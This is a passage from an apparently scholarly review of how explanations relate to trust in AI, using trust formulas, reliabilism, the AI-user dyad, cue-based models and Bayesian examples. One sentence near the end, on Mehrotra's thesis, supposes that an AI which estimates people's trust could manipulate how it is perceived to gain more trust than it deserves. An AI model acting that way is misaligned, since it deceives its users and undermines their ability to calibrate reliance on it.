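
S(m) = p(m)G − (1 − p(m))L

They then adopt two axioms. First, if p stays the same function of m, a person who plans more monitoring trusts less. Second, if monitoring stays the same, greater stakes mean more trust. Since G and L are fixed, the stakes can rise in the second case only if she becomes more confident in the other party.

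Many formulas would satisfy the axioms. Loi and colleagues choose one by assuming that each small addition to monitoring lowers trust, t, by an amount that is larger when trust is high and smaller when the stakes are high:

dt/dm = −t(m)^q / S(m)

They set trust at 1 when there is no monitoring and solve the equation. For q greater than 1, the solution is:

t(m) = [1 + (q − 1)I(m)]^(−1/(q − 1)), where I(m) is the integral of 1/S(x) from x = 0 to x = m

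The integral adds up the planned monitoring and gives each dollar more weight where the expected result is small. The parameter q controls how fast trust falls as monitoring grows. With q = 2, the formula becomes t(m) = 1/(1 + I(m)).

Their worked example is Claire, a chief executive who relies on her staff to complete a project. She expects to gain $150,000 if they succeed and lose $100,000 if they fail. Without monitoring, she gives them a 60% chance of success, so the stakes are 0.6 × 150,000 − 0.4 × 100,000 = $50,000. Loi and colleagues assume that her confidence rises linearly with spending on monitoring until it reaches certainty, and that each dollar spent adds one dollar to the stakes. If she plans to spend $65,000, her confidence is 86% and the stakes are $115,000. The integral is then ln(115,000/50,000), or about 0.83, and her trust is 1/1.83, or about 0.55.

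The second row of the following table is this example. The other rows apply the same formula, with q = 2, to invented changes.

| Confidence without monitoring | Planned monitoring | Confidence with monitoring | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0 | 60% | 1.00 |
| 60% | $65,000 | 86% | 0.55 |
| 60% | $85,000 | 94% | 0.50 |
| 80% | $65,000 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 80% | $20,000 | 88% | 0.85 |

Suppose Claire relies on an AI and receives explanations of its work. If the explanations raise her confidence in the AI from 60% to 80%, her trust rises to 0.66 if she spends the same amount on monitoring, and to 0.85 if she also cuts that spending to $20,000. But if she spends another $20,000 studying the explanations of each output and thinks no better of the AI itself, her trust falls to 0.50, even though she is more confident of success. The formula therefore separates confidence in the result from trust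 in the AI, which are easy to confuse in a questionnaire.

It also gives some odd results. Claire has full trust whenever she plans no monitoring, even if she gives her staff only a 41% chance of success, because the stakes are then still just above zero. If she were certain of success but spent $65,000 on monitoring out of habit, her trust would score lower. Loi and colleagues accept that high trust can exist without a belief that the other party is highly trustworthy, but few people would say that Claire fully trusts her staff when she leaves them unmonitored at those odds.

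They also point out that monitoring can increase with trustworthiness. An employer may leave a forgetful employee unsupervised because he ignores every correction, then start supervising him once he becomes conscientious enough to benefit from it. Under the formula, the initial lack of supervision counts as high trust in him.

Another difficulty is that the result depends on q. Claire's trust is 0.55 if q is 2 but about 0.43 if q is close to 1. To estimate q, a researcher has to ask her how much she would trust her staff at two low levels of monitoring, so the measure still depends partly on people's own ratings of their trust.

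Finally, the formula applies only when both parties share the goal. Loi and colleagues exclude the case of Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his regular habits, because Kant did not intend to help them tell the time. A credit model does not intend to help its users either, but Loi and colleagues mean the theory to cover AI, so they presumably have to count the purpose the designers gave the model as the model's goal.

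*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* applies the measure to AI and treats trust as the efficiency of appropriate reliance. It concludes that any reliance involves some trust. This makes trust easier to measure, but it also implies that an officer who follows the model only because the bank requires it trusts it to some degree, whatever she thinks of it.

### A tested record as a reason to trust

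Paradigmatic trust includes a belief that the AI is trustworthy, and the user needs a reason for that belief. In 2021, Durán and Jongsma considered how anyone could have a good reason to believe in a medical AI whose workings nobody can follow. Their answer was computational reliabilism, a theory that Durán and Formanek had developed in 2018 for computer simulations.

According to this theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence that it is reliable comes from outside the algorithm, from "reliability indicators". For simulations, these include tests of the software, checks that the results hold up when assumptions change, past successes and failures, and expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma note that medical AI needs its own versions of these indicators and probably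 some new ones.

Ferrario and Loi suggest a simple indicator for medicine: a doctor makes her own diagnosis in a series of cases and compares it with the AI's. This is practical, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy. An AI better than the doctor would look unreliable in the cases where it was right and she was wrong, unless she later learned the true diagnosis.

"Reliabilism" usually refers to the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the person knows that the process is reliable. On that view, even a doctor who had never seen test results would be justified in believing a reliable AI. Ferrario and Loi argue that computational reliabilism does not need such a strong claim. Its defenders want people to rely on AI whose reliability has been tested, and someone who thinks that justification requires evidence can agree that test results are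 evidence.

It is less clear whether the theory makes explanation unnecessary. Ferrario and Loi point out that Durán and Jongsma say more transparency "is not always necessary" but also say transparency is necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Ferrario and Loi think the first claim fits the theory better. This seems right, because if a long record of correct results can justify belief in an algorithm, it can do so even when nobody has explained the algorithm.

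Shen's *Trust in AI* supports the same conclusion, since it bases trust on black-box interaction and not on interpretation. A bank that can run a credit model on any application it chooses can learn how the model treats self-employed applicants, even if nobody can read the model's workings. If the bank could read the workings but not run the model, it would have to predict the model's behaviour without being able to test the prediction.

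*Trust, Explainability and AI* (Baron, 2025) argues that some kinds of trust may require explanation, but the kinds appropriate for AI do not. In Baron's view, people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning enough experience of the right sort to support a conclusion about future cases. Fan replied the same year that such systems are not proper objects of trust because they are opaque. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) defends Baron and argues that his case is stronger than Fan allows.

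The bank's inference from the model's record depends on whether new applicants resemble the tested ones. To judge this, the bank needs some idea of which features of an applicant affect the model's output. A record can justify trust without an explanation, but an explanation may help show which new cases the record applies to.

### Why explanations may add little to the user's trust

Ferrario and Loi combine justification, warrant and monitoring. Their ideal is paradigmatic trust, in which the user has good reasons to believe the AI is trustworthy, the AI's trustworthiness causes this belief, and the belief leads the user to check the AI less. They illustrate the possibilities with four physicians who use the same kind of medical AI.

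| Physician | Justified and warranted belief that the AI is trustworthy? | Checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-savvy and trained: has used the AI many times, knows its error patterns and has discussed its logic with its engineers | Yes | Low | Justified and warranted paradigmatic trust |
| Careful: finds the AI useful but too unreliable to follow blindly | Yes | High | Reflective trust only |
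| Enthusiastic: has heard good things from colleagues or likes the interface | No | Low | Simple trust, or unwarranted paradigmatic trust |
| Sceptical: started the job a few days ago and has never used the AI | No | High | Very little trust or none |

The careful physician is hard to place in the table. Ferrario and colleagues define a trustworthy party as one that people have good reasons to rely on without control. This physician thinks the AI achieves what it promises only under supervision, so by that definition she does not believe it is trustworthy. She believes it is useful, or perhaps that the AI and its supervisor together are trustworthy.

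With these distinctions in place, Ferrario and Loi argue that explanation is unlikely to add to a physician's trust in the AI. Their argument has the following steps:

1. Explanation fosters trust in an AI if and only if it supports a justified and warranted belief that the AI is trustworthy, and this belief leads the user to check less than they would have without the explanation.
2. The trustworthiness of an AI considered by itself is its reliability.
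3. Developers and hospitals can test reliability without explanations, and an explanation does not show how reliable an AI is.
4. A user who consults an explanation to decide whether an output is right is checking that output.
5. Explanation therefore gives the user little reason to think the AI reliable, and using it means more checking.
6. Explanation therefore contributes little or nothing to the user's justified and warranted trust in the AI.

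The first step is demanding. A physician may have read in a journal that the AI performed well, but work at a hospital that does not let her check its outputs. She has a justified belief and does no checking, but she lacks the required trust because she would check if she could. The first step also means that some experimental results do not count against the argument. Ferrario and Loi accept that explanations may lead some physicians to check less, but they deny that an explanation by itself justifies checking less.

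To support the third step, they compare two models. One is explainable, but developers have tested it only on limited data. The other is not explainable but has succeeded on a much larger and more varied set of cases. Physicians may find the first easier to accept, but they have no good reason to check it less than the second.

Their position seems to have hardened. Pedeferri (2021), in *The Meaning of “Explainability Fosters Trust in AI”*, summarises an earlier version of the paper. In that version, explanation could in theory support justified trust, but it did so in only a limited number of clinical interactions because of weaknesses in current explanation methods and in medical AI. Better methods could have overcome that objection but not the published one, since a physician who reads even a perfect explanation of an output is still checking it.

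The argument has two weak points. The first is the inference that explanations contribute little because they are not necessary. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but it contributes to many cases. Similarly, a hospital may be able to test an AI's reliability without explanations and still get better evidence by using both tests and explanations. The technology-savvy physician, for example, bases her belief on the AI's error patterns, but also on long discussions of its internal logic, which are explanations in the ordinary sense.

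The other weak point is that step 4 applies only to explanations of particular outputs that the user consults while relying on the AI. The engineers explained the system's logic before the physician began relying on it. Loi and colleagues don't count inquiries made before someone decides to rely on the other party, such as checking its reputation, as monitoring. By the same rule, studying how an AI works before using it is not monitoring, and what the physician learns might justify less monitoring later.

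An explanation might also replace a check that takes more effort. If a heat map settles a doubt that the physician would otherwise have taken to a colleague, she monitors the AI less overall. Her trust would then be higher by Loi and colleagues' formula. Under the first step of the argument, however, this would not count as trust, because the heat map made checking easier without changing her belief about the AI.

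### Checks that build trust later

Ferrario and Loi argue that monitoring an AI cannot raise a physician's trust in it while she is doing the monitoring. One objection is that monitoring can build trust over time, since a physician who examines the explanations of 200 outputs and finds hardly any errors seems to have good reason to check less in future. Ferrario and Loi accept that explanation can increase future trust, but only if developers used it to correct faults and make the AI more reliable. They add that developers must confirm this improvement with independent tests, so the contribution of explanation is "indirect and inessential".

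The reply is too restrictive about the future, though it is correct about the past. The 200 checks gave the physician evidence about the AI even if nobody changed it afterwards. If she soon learned the true diagnosis in every case, the explanations would add little to the AI's record of right and wrong answers. But true answers often arrive late or never, as with a bank's loan decisions. Some of the loan officer's best evidence may then be whether the model's reasons were sensible, provided the explanations are faithful and her own judgement is sound.

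A different objection is that an AI can do well on a test by using shortcuts. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that had learned to recognise horses partly from a source tag printed on many of the horse photographs. The test photographs had the same tags, so the classifier did well for a reason that would not carry over to photographs without them. Heat maps of the areas that influenced its decisions exposed the problem.

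Ferrario and Loi consider a version of this objection in which a patient learns that developers used explanation methods to examine an AI before its release, and regards this as a reason to trust it. They reply that explanations may help developers find faults, but that developers can assess the final system's reliability independently of those explanations. In the horse example, a researcher could remove the tags, or add them to pictures of other things, and measure how the classifier's accuracy changed.

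This shows that a test can confirm a classifier's use of a shortcut, but someone first has to think of the test. The classifier could have relied on countless other features of the photographs, and no test set varies them all. The researchers knew which test to run because of the explanation. Explanations therefore seem to help justify belief in an AI's reliability whenever the test data may share a flaw with the training data. Developers and auditors are the main users of explanations for this purpose, and a physician benefits by trusting their work, without reading any explanations herself.

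### Trust in the AI and its user together

Ferrario and Loi argue that people have been looking at the wrong object of trust, not that explanation is useless for trust. A patient usually receives a diagnosis from a physician who used an AI, rather than from the AI alone. She can therefore ask whether the physician and the AI together, which Ferrario and Loi call the AI-user dyad, are reliable. The physician is then part of what the patient trusts, rather than the one who trusts.

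Ferrario and Loi give the example of an experienced dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. He hesitates to overrule the AI because it is on average more accurate than physicians with his experience. He then looks at a heat map and sees that the AI's answer depended mostly on areas of the image far from the lesion. Since these areas are very unlikely to have anything to do with the disease, he follows his own judgement. Monitoring the AI this closely means that he doesn't fully trust it, but it may have made the diagnosis more reliable. Ferrario and Loi conclude that the public can trust AI only if the public can trust at least some users not to trust AI completely.

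They give no formula for the dyad's reliability, but it is easy to write one for a task with two possible answers. Let a be the AI's accuracy, d the share of its errors that the user catches, and f the share of its right answers that the user wrongly overrides. The dyad is right when the AI is right and the user leaves the answer alone, or when the AI is wrong and the user reverses the answer:

dyad accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

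The following figures are invented for illustration.

| AI's accuracy (a) | Errors caught (d) | Right answers overridden (f) | Dyad's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 50% | 2% | 93.2% |
| 90% | 50% | 6% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 82.0% |
| 99% | 50% | 2% | 97.5% |

When an AI is 90% accurate, a user who catches half of its errors does better than the AI alone if she overrides 2% of its right answers, but slightly worse if she overrides 6%. Right answers are so much more common than errors that overriding even a small share of them can cancel the benefit of catching many errors. A user who overrides one answer in ten at random does much worse, so overriding helps only if most of the overridden answers are wrong.

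The user improves on the AI only if d/f is greater than a/(1 − a), so a more accurate AI is harder for a human supervisor to improve on. If the AI is 90% accurate, she must catch errors at more than nine times the rate at which she overrides right answers. If it is 99% accurate, the ratio must exceed 99. This is why the user in the last row does harm, even though she is as careful as the one in the second.

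The same calculation applies to the explanation. Suppose that without explanations a physician catches 30% of the errors of an AI with 90% accuracy and overrides 1% of its right answers, so the dyad is right 92.1% of the time. With explanations, she catches 50% of the errors but overrides 4% of the right answers, because the explanations make some of them look suspicious. The dyad's accuracy falls to 91.4%. The dermatologist's reasoning about the heat map could have this effect if the AI's correct diagnoses also produced strange heat maps fairly often. With more than two possible answers, the requirement is stricter, since a physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

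Ferrario and Loi say that explanation may improve the dyad if it helps physicians detect errors, but they cite the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who doubts that physicians can detect them. They propose measuring how accurate people's decisions are when they use explanations, and testing whether the dyad's trustworthiness causes the public's trust.

They also think that explanation can stand in for evidence about dyads. Developers can test an AI on thousands of stored cases, but evidence about how well a particular physician works with it is harder to produce. Hospitals are also unlikely to publish such evidence, because it could shame the physician and the institution. A patient might therefore take her physician's access to explanations as a sign that the dyad is reliable. The table suggests that this sign is weak, because the physicians in the second and third rows could have the same AI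 and the same explanations, and the patient could not tell which of them was treating her. The sign would become useful if experiments showed that explanations improve most dyads that use a particular system.

The user's trust and the public's trust can also conflict. If explanations persuaded the physician in the second row to stop checking, she would trust the AI more, but the dyad's accuracy would fall from 93.2% to 90%. A patient who knew this would have reason to trust the dyad less. A hospital's report that its physicians trust the AI more therefore doesn't give patients a reason for confidence.

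### Who trusts what

The dyad is one of many possible objects of trust. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) analysed writing on trust in AI to find out who trusts, what they trust and on what basis. The analysis started from 78 texts that a working group of the non-profit Partnership on AI collected. Only 37% of the corpus dealt with the specific things people might trust, such as the data, the algorithm or the company behind it.

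They found three broad types of truster. The table applies them to lending.

| Truster | Example | Position |
|---|---|---|
| User | The loan officer | Works with the AI knowingly and can follow it, override it or stop using it |
| Subject | The applicant | Lives with the AI's recommendations and usually cannot refuse its use |
| Controller | The developer, the bank that buys the model, or a regulator | Applies formal criteria and determines what the AI is like |

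Each of them can trust the technology, the organisation that develops or uses it, or the structures around both, such as laws and oversight. These kinds of trust influence one another. Knowles and colleagues cite evidence that people who lose trust in an algorithm can also lose trust in the organisation behind it.

The dyad is not among these objects, since it is partly technology and partly a person. The closest idea is what some of the literature calls "meta-trust", one person's trust that another person's trust in automation is appropriate. This is very nearly what Ferrario and Loi ask of patients, and it also applies to a bank manager who wonders whether her officers follow the credit model too readily.

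The trusters need different explanations. The officer needs one that helps her recognise wrong recommendations, and the developer needs one that exposes faults such as shortcuts. Knowles and colleagues report that subjects seem to care less about how an AI works than about why it reached its decision, because they want to understand an unfavourable decision or avoid one. An applicant may find it more useful to learn that a higher income would have changed the result than to read a full account of the model.

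Explanations also address only some of the reasons people trust AI. Most of the literature treats trust as a matter of understanding, but trust also depends on people's dealings with those who build and use AI, and on feelings such as a sense of betrayal. Knowles and colleagues link public anxiety about AI to the perception that the organisations using it operate without restraint. Even a very good explanation of one credit decision would not address that concern, because the applicant still would not learn who supervises the bank.

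## How users infer trustworthiness from explanations

A loan officer cannot directly observe how capable a credit model is, so she has to use its recommendations, its explanations, the screen they appear on and perhaps an accuracy figure in the manual to infer whether it will do what she expects. Jacovi and colleagues ask what caused her belief, and Ferrario and Loi ask whether she has good reasons for it, but they say little about how she forms it from what she sees.

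Several other models of this step treat an explanation as a cue, meaning any information that people use to judge whether an AI is trustworthy. In these models, an explanation can mislead for the same reasons as other cues, such as a well-known logo or a colleague's praise.

### From actual to perceived trustworthiness

Psychologists have long studied how people judge traits they cannot observe. Someone who meets a talkative stranger in colourful clothes may conclude that he is an extravert. Whether this is right depends on how closely talkativeness and colourful clothes go with extraversion, and on whether the observer noticed these cues and gave them suitable weight. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to machines. In its trustworthiness assessment model (TrAM), nobody can observe an AI's actual trustworthiness directly,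 so users estimate it from cues. Their estimate is the AI's perceived trustworthiness. Visser and colleagues describe an earlier version of the model that Schlicker and Langer published in 2021.

The estimate is accurate only if the cues meet four conditions. The right-hand column of the table shows how an explanation might fail each of them in the loan officer's case.

| Condition | What it requires | How an explanation can fail |
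|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The cue varies with the AI's actual trustworthiness | It looks equally sensible whether the model is right or wrong |
| Availability | The user has access to the cue | The software shows explanations only for refusals |
| Detection | The user notices the cue | It is behind a link that she has no time to open |
| Utilization | The user interprets the cue correctly and gives it suitable weight | She takes the number of bars in a chart as a sign of accuracy |

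Failures compound along this chain. Suppose a relevant explanation is available for 80% of applications, the officer notices 60% of those explanations, and she correctly interprets 70% of the ones she notices. Explanations then help her with only about 34% of applications (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7). These figures are invented, but they show why a good explanation method may have little effect in practice.

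In the TrAM, research on explainable AI tries to make relevant cues available. Whether users detect and utilize these cues depends on the interface and on the users themselves. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that a few personal experiences with a system influence laypeople more than large-scale test results do, and that early errors influence them more than later ones. An officer who sees two strange explanations on her first morning may therefore discount a model that did well on thousands of past applications.

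The TrAM also includes the user's own standards, which Schlicker and colleagues compare to a list of requirements. A novice might consider a diagnostic system trustworthy at 85% accuracy because it does better than she would, while an expert might require 95%. The same system can also meet a standard for one user and fail it for another. If a light-skinned user and a dark-skinned user both require 90% accuracy in recognising melanoma, a system that achieves 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin is trustworthy only for the light-skinned user.

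This fits the definition of trustworthiness as the capability to do what the user expects, but it has the odd consequence that a user can make an AI more trustworthy by expecting less of it. Schlicker and colleagues accept this and suggest that lower standards may be useful for people who expect near perfection.

As the user assesses the AI, she ticks the requirements she thinks it meets, crosses out those she thinks it fails, and leaves empty those she is still uncertain about. She becomes willing to trust it once she perceives enough evidence in its favour, with disposition and stakes affecting her willingness as they do in Mayer and colleagues' model. An explanation showing that the credit model penalises self-employed applicants would replace an empty box with a cross, reducing both her uncertainty and her trust.

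Schlicker and colleagues also distinguish between accurate and justified assessments. A user may interpret every available cue correctly and still misjudge the AI because a cue she needed was missing. Calling her trust "miscalibrated" would then blame her for the developer's omission.

The TrAM is a conceptual model, and Schlicker and colleagues present no data for it. They concede that people may not know which cues they used or be able to state their standards, which makes the model hard to test. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) applies the TrAM to how students and employees perceive their university's chatbot and ChatGPT, and argues that the same logic extends to users' perceptions in general. This breadth is useful for organising research, but the model rules out very little because it fits almost any perception.

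### Careful judgements and shortcuts

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, look more closely at how people use a cue once they have noticed it. Their MATCH model begins with an AI's ability, benevolence and integrity, as Lee and See adapted them for machines. Users learn about these from the AI's outputs, information about how it works, and the ways they can interact with it. They then use systematic or heuristic processing to judge whether to trust the AI.

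In systematic processing, people examine the content of a cue and reason about it. In heuristic processing, they apply a rule of thumb, such as "experts approved this, so it must be good". People tend to use such shortcuts when they lack the ability or the motivation to reason carefully. An officer who must finish forty files before five o'clock may be able to reason carefully but lack the motivation.

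Explanations can trigger the "explainability heuristic", a shortcut in which people assume that an AI is capable because it can explain itself, even if they don't read the explanation. A chart beside the recommendation could raise the officer's trust even if the information in the chart should have lowered it.

Shortcuts can be reasonable, since nobody has time to examine everything. For example, it is reasonable to follow a regulator's certificate if the regulator is competent. Liao and Sundar therefore ask whether a heuristic is well founded for a particular user in a particular setting. Their example is HealthChecker, a hypothetical app that suggests diagnoses from a list of symptoms. Its users are Eric, a patient with no expertise in medicine or AI, and Jessie, a primary care doctor. The table gives Liao and Sundar's ratings of how likely each cue is to lead to well-calibrated trust.

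| Cue | Jessie, the doctor | Eric, the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The suggested diagnosis | High | Low |
| Figures for accuracy, fairness and robustness | Medium | Medium |
| Explanation listing the most important symptoms | High | Low |
| Documentation and certification | High | High |
| Doctors' ratings of the app's diagnoses | Not applicable | High |

The same explanation helps Jessie judge the app and may lead Eric to trust it too much. He would do better to look at what doctors think of its diagnoses. These ratings come from reasoning and earlier research, since nobody built the app or tested it on patients. The high rating for Jessie seems generous. She can tell whether the listed symptoms are good medical reasons for the diagnosis, but she cannot tell from her training whether the model based the diagnosis on them.

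MATCH also offers an explanation for why experiments often find that information about an AI increases trust even when people should not rely on the AI. Liao and Sundar suggest that such information may improve users' opinion of the developers' intentions or of the AI's process, without changing their opinion of its ability. A single trust score would not show which of these opinions had changed. The officer might reasonably think better of the bank for being open, but the bank's openness is not a reason to approve the next application.

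### Cues from developers and other people

Developers choose many of the cues that users see, and some want users to trust a poor product. Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if developers use it truthfully, if it reflects a real attribute of the AI, and if it leads its intended users to well-calibrated trust. Researchers can test the last condition the same way they test for warranted trust, by varying the AI's quality. Truthfulness is harder to ensure, because dishonest developers can display the same cues as honest ones.

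Liao and Sundar's remedy is for the industry to prefer "expensive" cues. The idea comes from signalling theories in biology, in which a signal is reliable if lower-quality individuals lack the resources to produce it. Publishing an accuracy figure takes little effort, building a clear visual explanation takes more, and building a record of successful audits takes a lot of time and effort. Liao and Sundar warn that preferring expensive cues could put small companies at a disadvantage.

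The cost of a good explanation interface does not by itself distinguish good developers from bad ones, because the interface costs about the same whether the model behind it is excellent or poor. A demanding audit is more informative because a poor model would probably fail it. A signal is informative only if it is harder for an untrustworthy AI to produce than for a trustworthy one, and explanations meet this condition only if a poor model's explanations tend to look poor.

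Much of what users know about an AI comes from other people's assessments. Schlicker and colleagues call this information "secondary cues" and describe how it spreads. A developer tests the credit model and publishes figures. A certification body uses these figures and its own tests to award a label. The bank's managers see the label and praise the model, and the officer hears the praise. Relying on earlier assessments saves work, but the information changes as it is passed on. For instance, a developer who reports only overall accuracy may leave the certification body without the figures it needs.

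Secondary cues also reflect the standards of the people who produced them. Suppose a certification body calls the credit model "trustworthy AI" because its accuracy is stable and its data are secure. An applicant may take the label to mean that the model treats people fairly, which the body never examined. Schlicker and colleagues recommend publishing a summary of the standards alongside any such label.

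### Behaviour that matches expectations

People also judge an AI by whether it behaves as they think it should. Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, break this inference into steps:

1. An observer forms a mental model of how the AI should perform a task, based on its appearance, past interactions with it and knowledge of how the task is usually done.
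2. The AI acts, and the observer compares its behaviour with the mental model.
3. A discrepancy between the two, which they write as Δ, makes the observer more uncertain.
4. If uncertainty is low, the observer assumes that the AI has the qualities needed to reach the goal and considers it trustworthy.

People watching a robot pour water into a glass, for example, expect it to succeed if it moves smoothly and doubt that it has the necessary skill if it moves awkwardly. Three other perceptions affect the observer's uncertainty. The first is transparency, since information about the AI helps people predict it, although too much can confuse them. The second is whether people think its rules came from human programmers or from machine learning, which may seem more alien. The third is human oversight, which reassures people because they find a human supervisor easier to predict.

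The inference is unreliable if the observer's mental model is wrong. How gracefully a robot moves, for example, may not indicate whether it will spill a drink or miss the glass. Similarly, the officer may find a language model's fluent explanation close to what she would expect from an experienced colleague. The discrepancy is then small and she feels little uncertainty, but this is evidence of the model's capability only if capable models produce such prose more often than incapable ones. Human oversight can also reassure her without good reason, because a supervisor may catch very few errors.

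Bisconti and colleagues start from an international standard that defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable manner". They restate it as an attribute that results from meeting those expectations, dropping the reference to verification. They still require the AI to have the qualities the observer infers, but none of the four steps lets the observer check this. Their account therefore explains why people consider an AI trustworthy better than it explains when that judgment is correct.

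### Engineering for trustworthiness instead of trust

Since the inference can fail in so many ways, developers might do better to concentrate on the AI itself. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) reaches this conclusion after rejecting the explainability-trust hypothesis in its general form. It argues that an explanation may not raise trust if the user's trust is already as high as it can go, if the explanation reveals a fault, or if the user cannot understand it or use it to evaluate the system.

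By their definition, a system counts as trustworthy to a particular person, in a particular setting, exactly when two conditions hold:

- (a) the system works properly there, and
- (b) if the person believed that it did, this belief would be justified.

"Works properly" is deliberately vague, but it can include more than the written specification. A hiring system, for instance, has to be fair even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement. Because of condition (b), a system may be trustworthy to one person but not to another. An engineer who understands a new cancer detection system in detail may be justified in believing that it works, while an oncologist who knows nothing about its workings is not.

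Accurate explanations can therefore make a system more trustworthy by helping people understand it well enough to justify a belief in it. Kästner and colleagues describe this as a theoretical claim, because experiments can show what people believe but not whether they would be justified in believing it. The claim is plausible, but it depends on how trustworthiness is defined. By their definition, the system would become more trustworthy to the oncologist if the engineer explained it to her, even if it detected cancer no better than before. If trustworthiness is only the AI's capability, the explanation improves the justification for her trust instead. As computational reliabilism implies, a tested record could also satisfy condition (b).

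Kästner and colleagues give three reasons for putting trustworthiness before trust:

- **Control:** designers can influence how well a system works and what evidence they supply with it. They have much less influence over people's past experiences, general attitudes and friends' opinions.
- **Morality:** a racist system for assessing defendants is more likely to do wrong in court than a fair one, whether or not the judge trusts it.
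- **Durability:** people who trust a bad system will probably lose that trust when it fails, whereas a good system can earn trust through experience.

The moral argument is the weakest of these, because a judge who distrusts the racist system and ignores it may prevent most of the harm, and a fair system that nobody uses does little good. The advice is still sound for developers who have to choose, but it doesn't solve the problem of how users infer trustworthiness. Kästner and colleagues show this with an elderly person who knows that a navigation system is reliable but still does not trust it.

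### When perceived and actual trustworthiness match

Mehrotra (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, expresses the desired match in symbols. Let TW_a(h) be the trustworthiness of an AI agent a with respect to a human h, and let B_h stand for what the human believes. The human's trust in the agent is then:

T(h, a) = B_h(TW_a(h))

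Trust is appropriate if the human's belief about the agent's trustworthiness, B_h(TW_a(h)), equals its actual trustworthiness, TW_a(h). This formalizes Lee and See's idea of calibration. Trustworthiness is relative to the human because, in the model that Mehrotra adopts from Mayer and colleagues, benevolence and integrity depend on both parties. In one example from the thesis, Alice trusts Bob to babysit, but Charlie does not, because he had a bad experience with Bob and wants his children in bed by six instead of eight.

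In the same notation, B_a(TW_a(h)) is the AI's estimate of its own trustworthiness, and B_a(B_h(TW_a(h))) is its estimate of how much the human trusts it. If both estimates are accurate, the AI can detect a mismatch and correct it with an explanation. Suppose a credit model estimates that its predictions are correct for 60% of self-employed applicants, but the officer follows them as if they were correct for 90%. The model could then display a warning about those applicants.

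This proposal needs an AI that can estimate its own reliability, which is hardest in unusual cases, where a warning would be most useful. An AI that estimates people's trust could also use those estimates to gain more trust than it deserves. Mehrotra notes that a self-aware agent might change its own trustworthiness or just "how it lets the human perceive it". The definition of appropriate trust covers only what a person believes, so it includes a lucky guess and a correct belief held by someone who refuses to take any risk.

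Mehrotra also ran an experiment comparing explanations that express integrity through honesty, transparency or fairness. It measured appropriate trust separately from participants' subjective trust and from how useful they found the explanations. For the loan officer, an honest explanation might give the model's uncertainty, a transparent one might show how the model weighed the applicant's income, and a fair one might include a warning that the training data covered few self-employed people. Later studies in the thesis compared text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system, with both expert and lay users.

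Measuring the two kinds of trust separately matters because users may trust an AI more than they should when it sounds honest. A developer can make any model display the sentence "I may be wrong about this applicant". The sentence helps the officer only if it appears more often when the model is likely to be wrong.

### The inference as Bayesian updating

Probability theory can show how much an explanation should change a user's mind. Let R mean that the AI's output is right, W that it is wrong, and E that its explanation looks sensible to the user. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the output is right once she has seen a sensible explanation:

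P(R | E) = P(E | R)P(R) / [P(E | R)P(R) + P(E | W)P(W)]

All figures in this example are invented. Before seeing the explanation, the officer gives the output a 0.7 chance of being right, which matches the model's accuracy. The model gives sensible-looking explanations for 80% of its right outputs and 60% of its wrong ones. If she sees a sensible-looking explanation, her new estimate should be 0.56/(0.56 + 0.18), or 0.757, so the explanation justifies only a small increase in confidence.

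Suppose a second officer assumes that sensible explanations accompany only 20% of wrong outputs. Her estimate rises to 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or 0.903. Her starting accuracy and calculation are correct, but she trusts the output too much because she overestimates how informative explanations are.

She makes the same mistake when an explanation looks odd. Out of 100 outputs, 14 right ones and 12 wrong ones have odd explanations, so an output with an odd explanation is still right 54% of the time. She estimates 37%. If she reversed those 26 recommendations, she would make 68 right decisions, compared with 70 if she always followed the model.

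The next table extends the example. In every row, the model is correct 70% of the time and gives sensible explanations for 80% of its correct outputs.

| Wrong outputs with sensible explanations | What the officer assumes | Her estimate after a sensible explanation | Her estimate after an odd one | Her average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.757 | 0.538 | 0.700 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.903 | 0.368 | 0.764 |
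| 80% | 80% | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.903 | 0.368 | 0.796 |

In the last two rows, explanations look equally good whether the output is right or wrong, perhaps because they don't describe how the model works or because the officer cannot follow them. These explanations are uninformative, so her belief should stay at 0.7. But if she assumes that wrong outputs rarely have sensible explanations, the explanations raise her average estimate to almost 0.8.

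In the first row, where a user starts with an accurate estimate and knows how informative the explanations are, explanations raise her confidence in some outputs and lower it in others, but her average confidence does not change. For the explainability-trust hypothesis, this implies that if explanations do raise average confidence in an AI's outputs, users were probably too pessimistic at the start or are overestimating what the explanations tell them. The increase would be desirable only in the first case.

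Users can easily overestimate explanations in this way. The officer sees that an explanation is sensible, but to know how much this means, she has to know how often wrong outputs also have sensible explanations. She could learn this by tracking the outcomes of many decisions. In this example, a sensible explanation justifies 95% confidence only if fewer than one in ten wrong outputs have one.

### What the formula omits and what it adds

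Bayes' rule captures the relevance of a cue, which depends on the ratio of P(E | R) to P(E | W), but leaves out most of the other conditions in the TrAM. The calculation starts after the officer has noticed the explanation and decided that it looks sensible, so it doesn't account for whether the link to the explanation is hidden or the officer is in a hurry.

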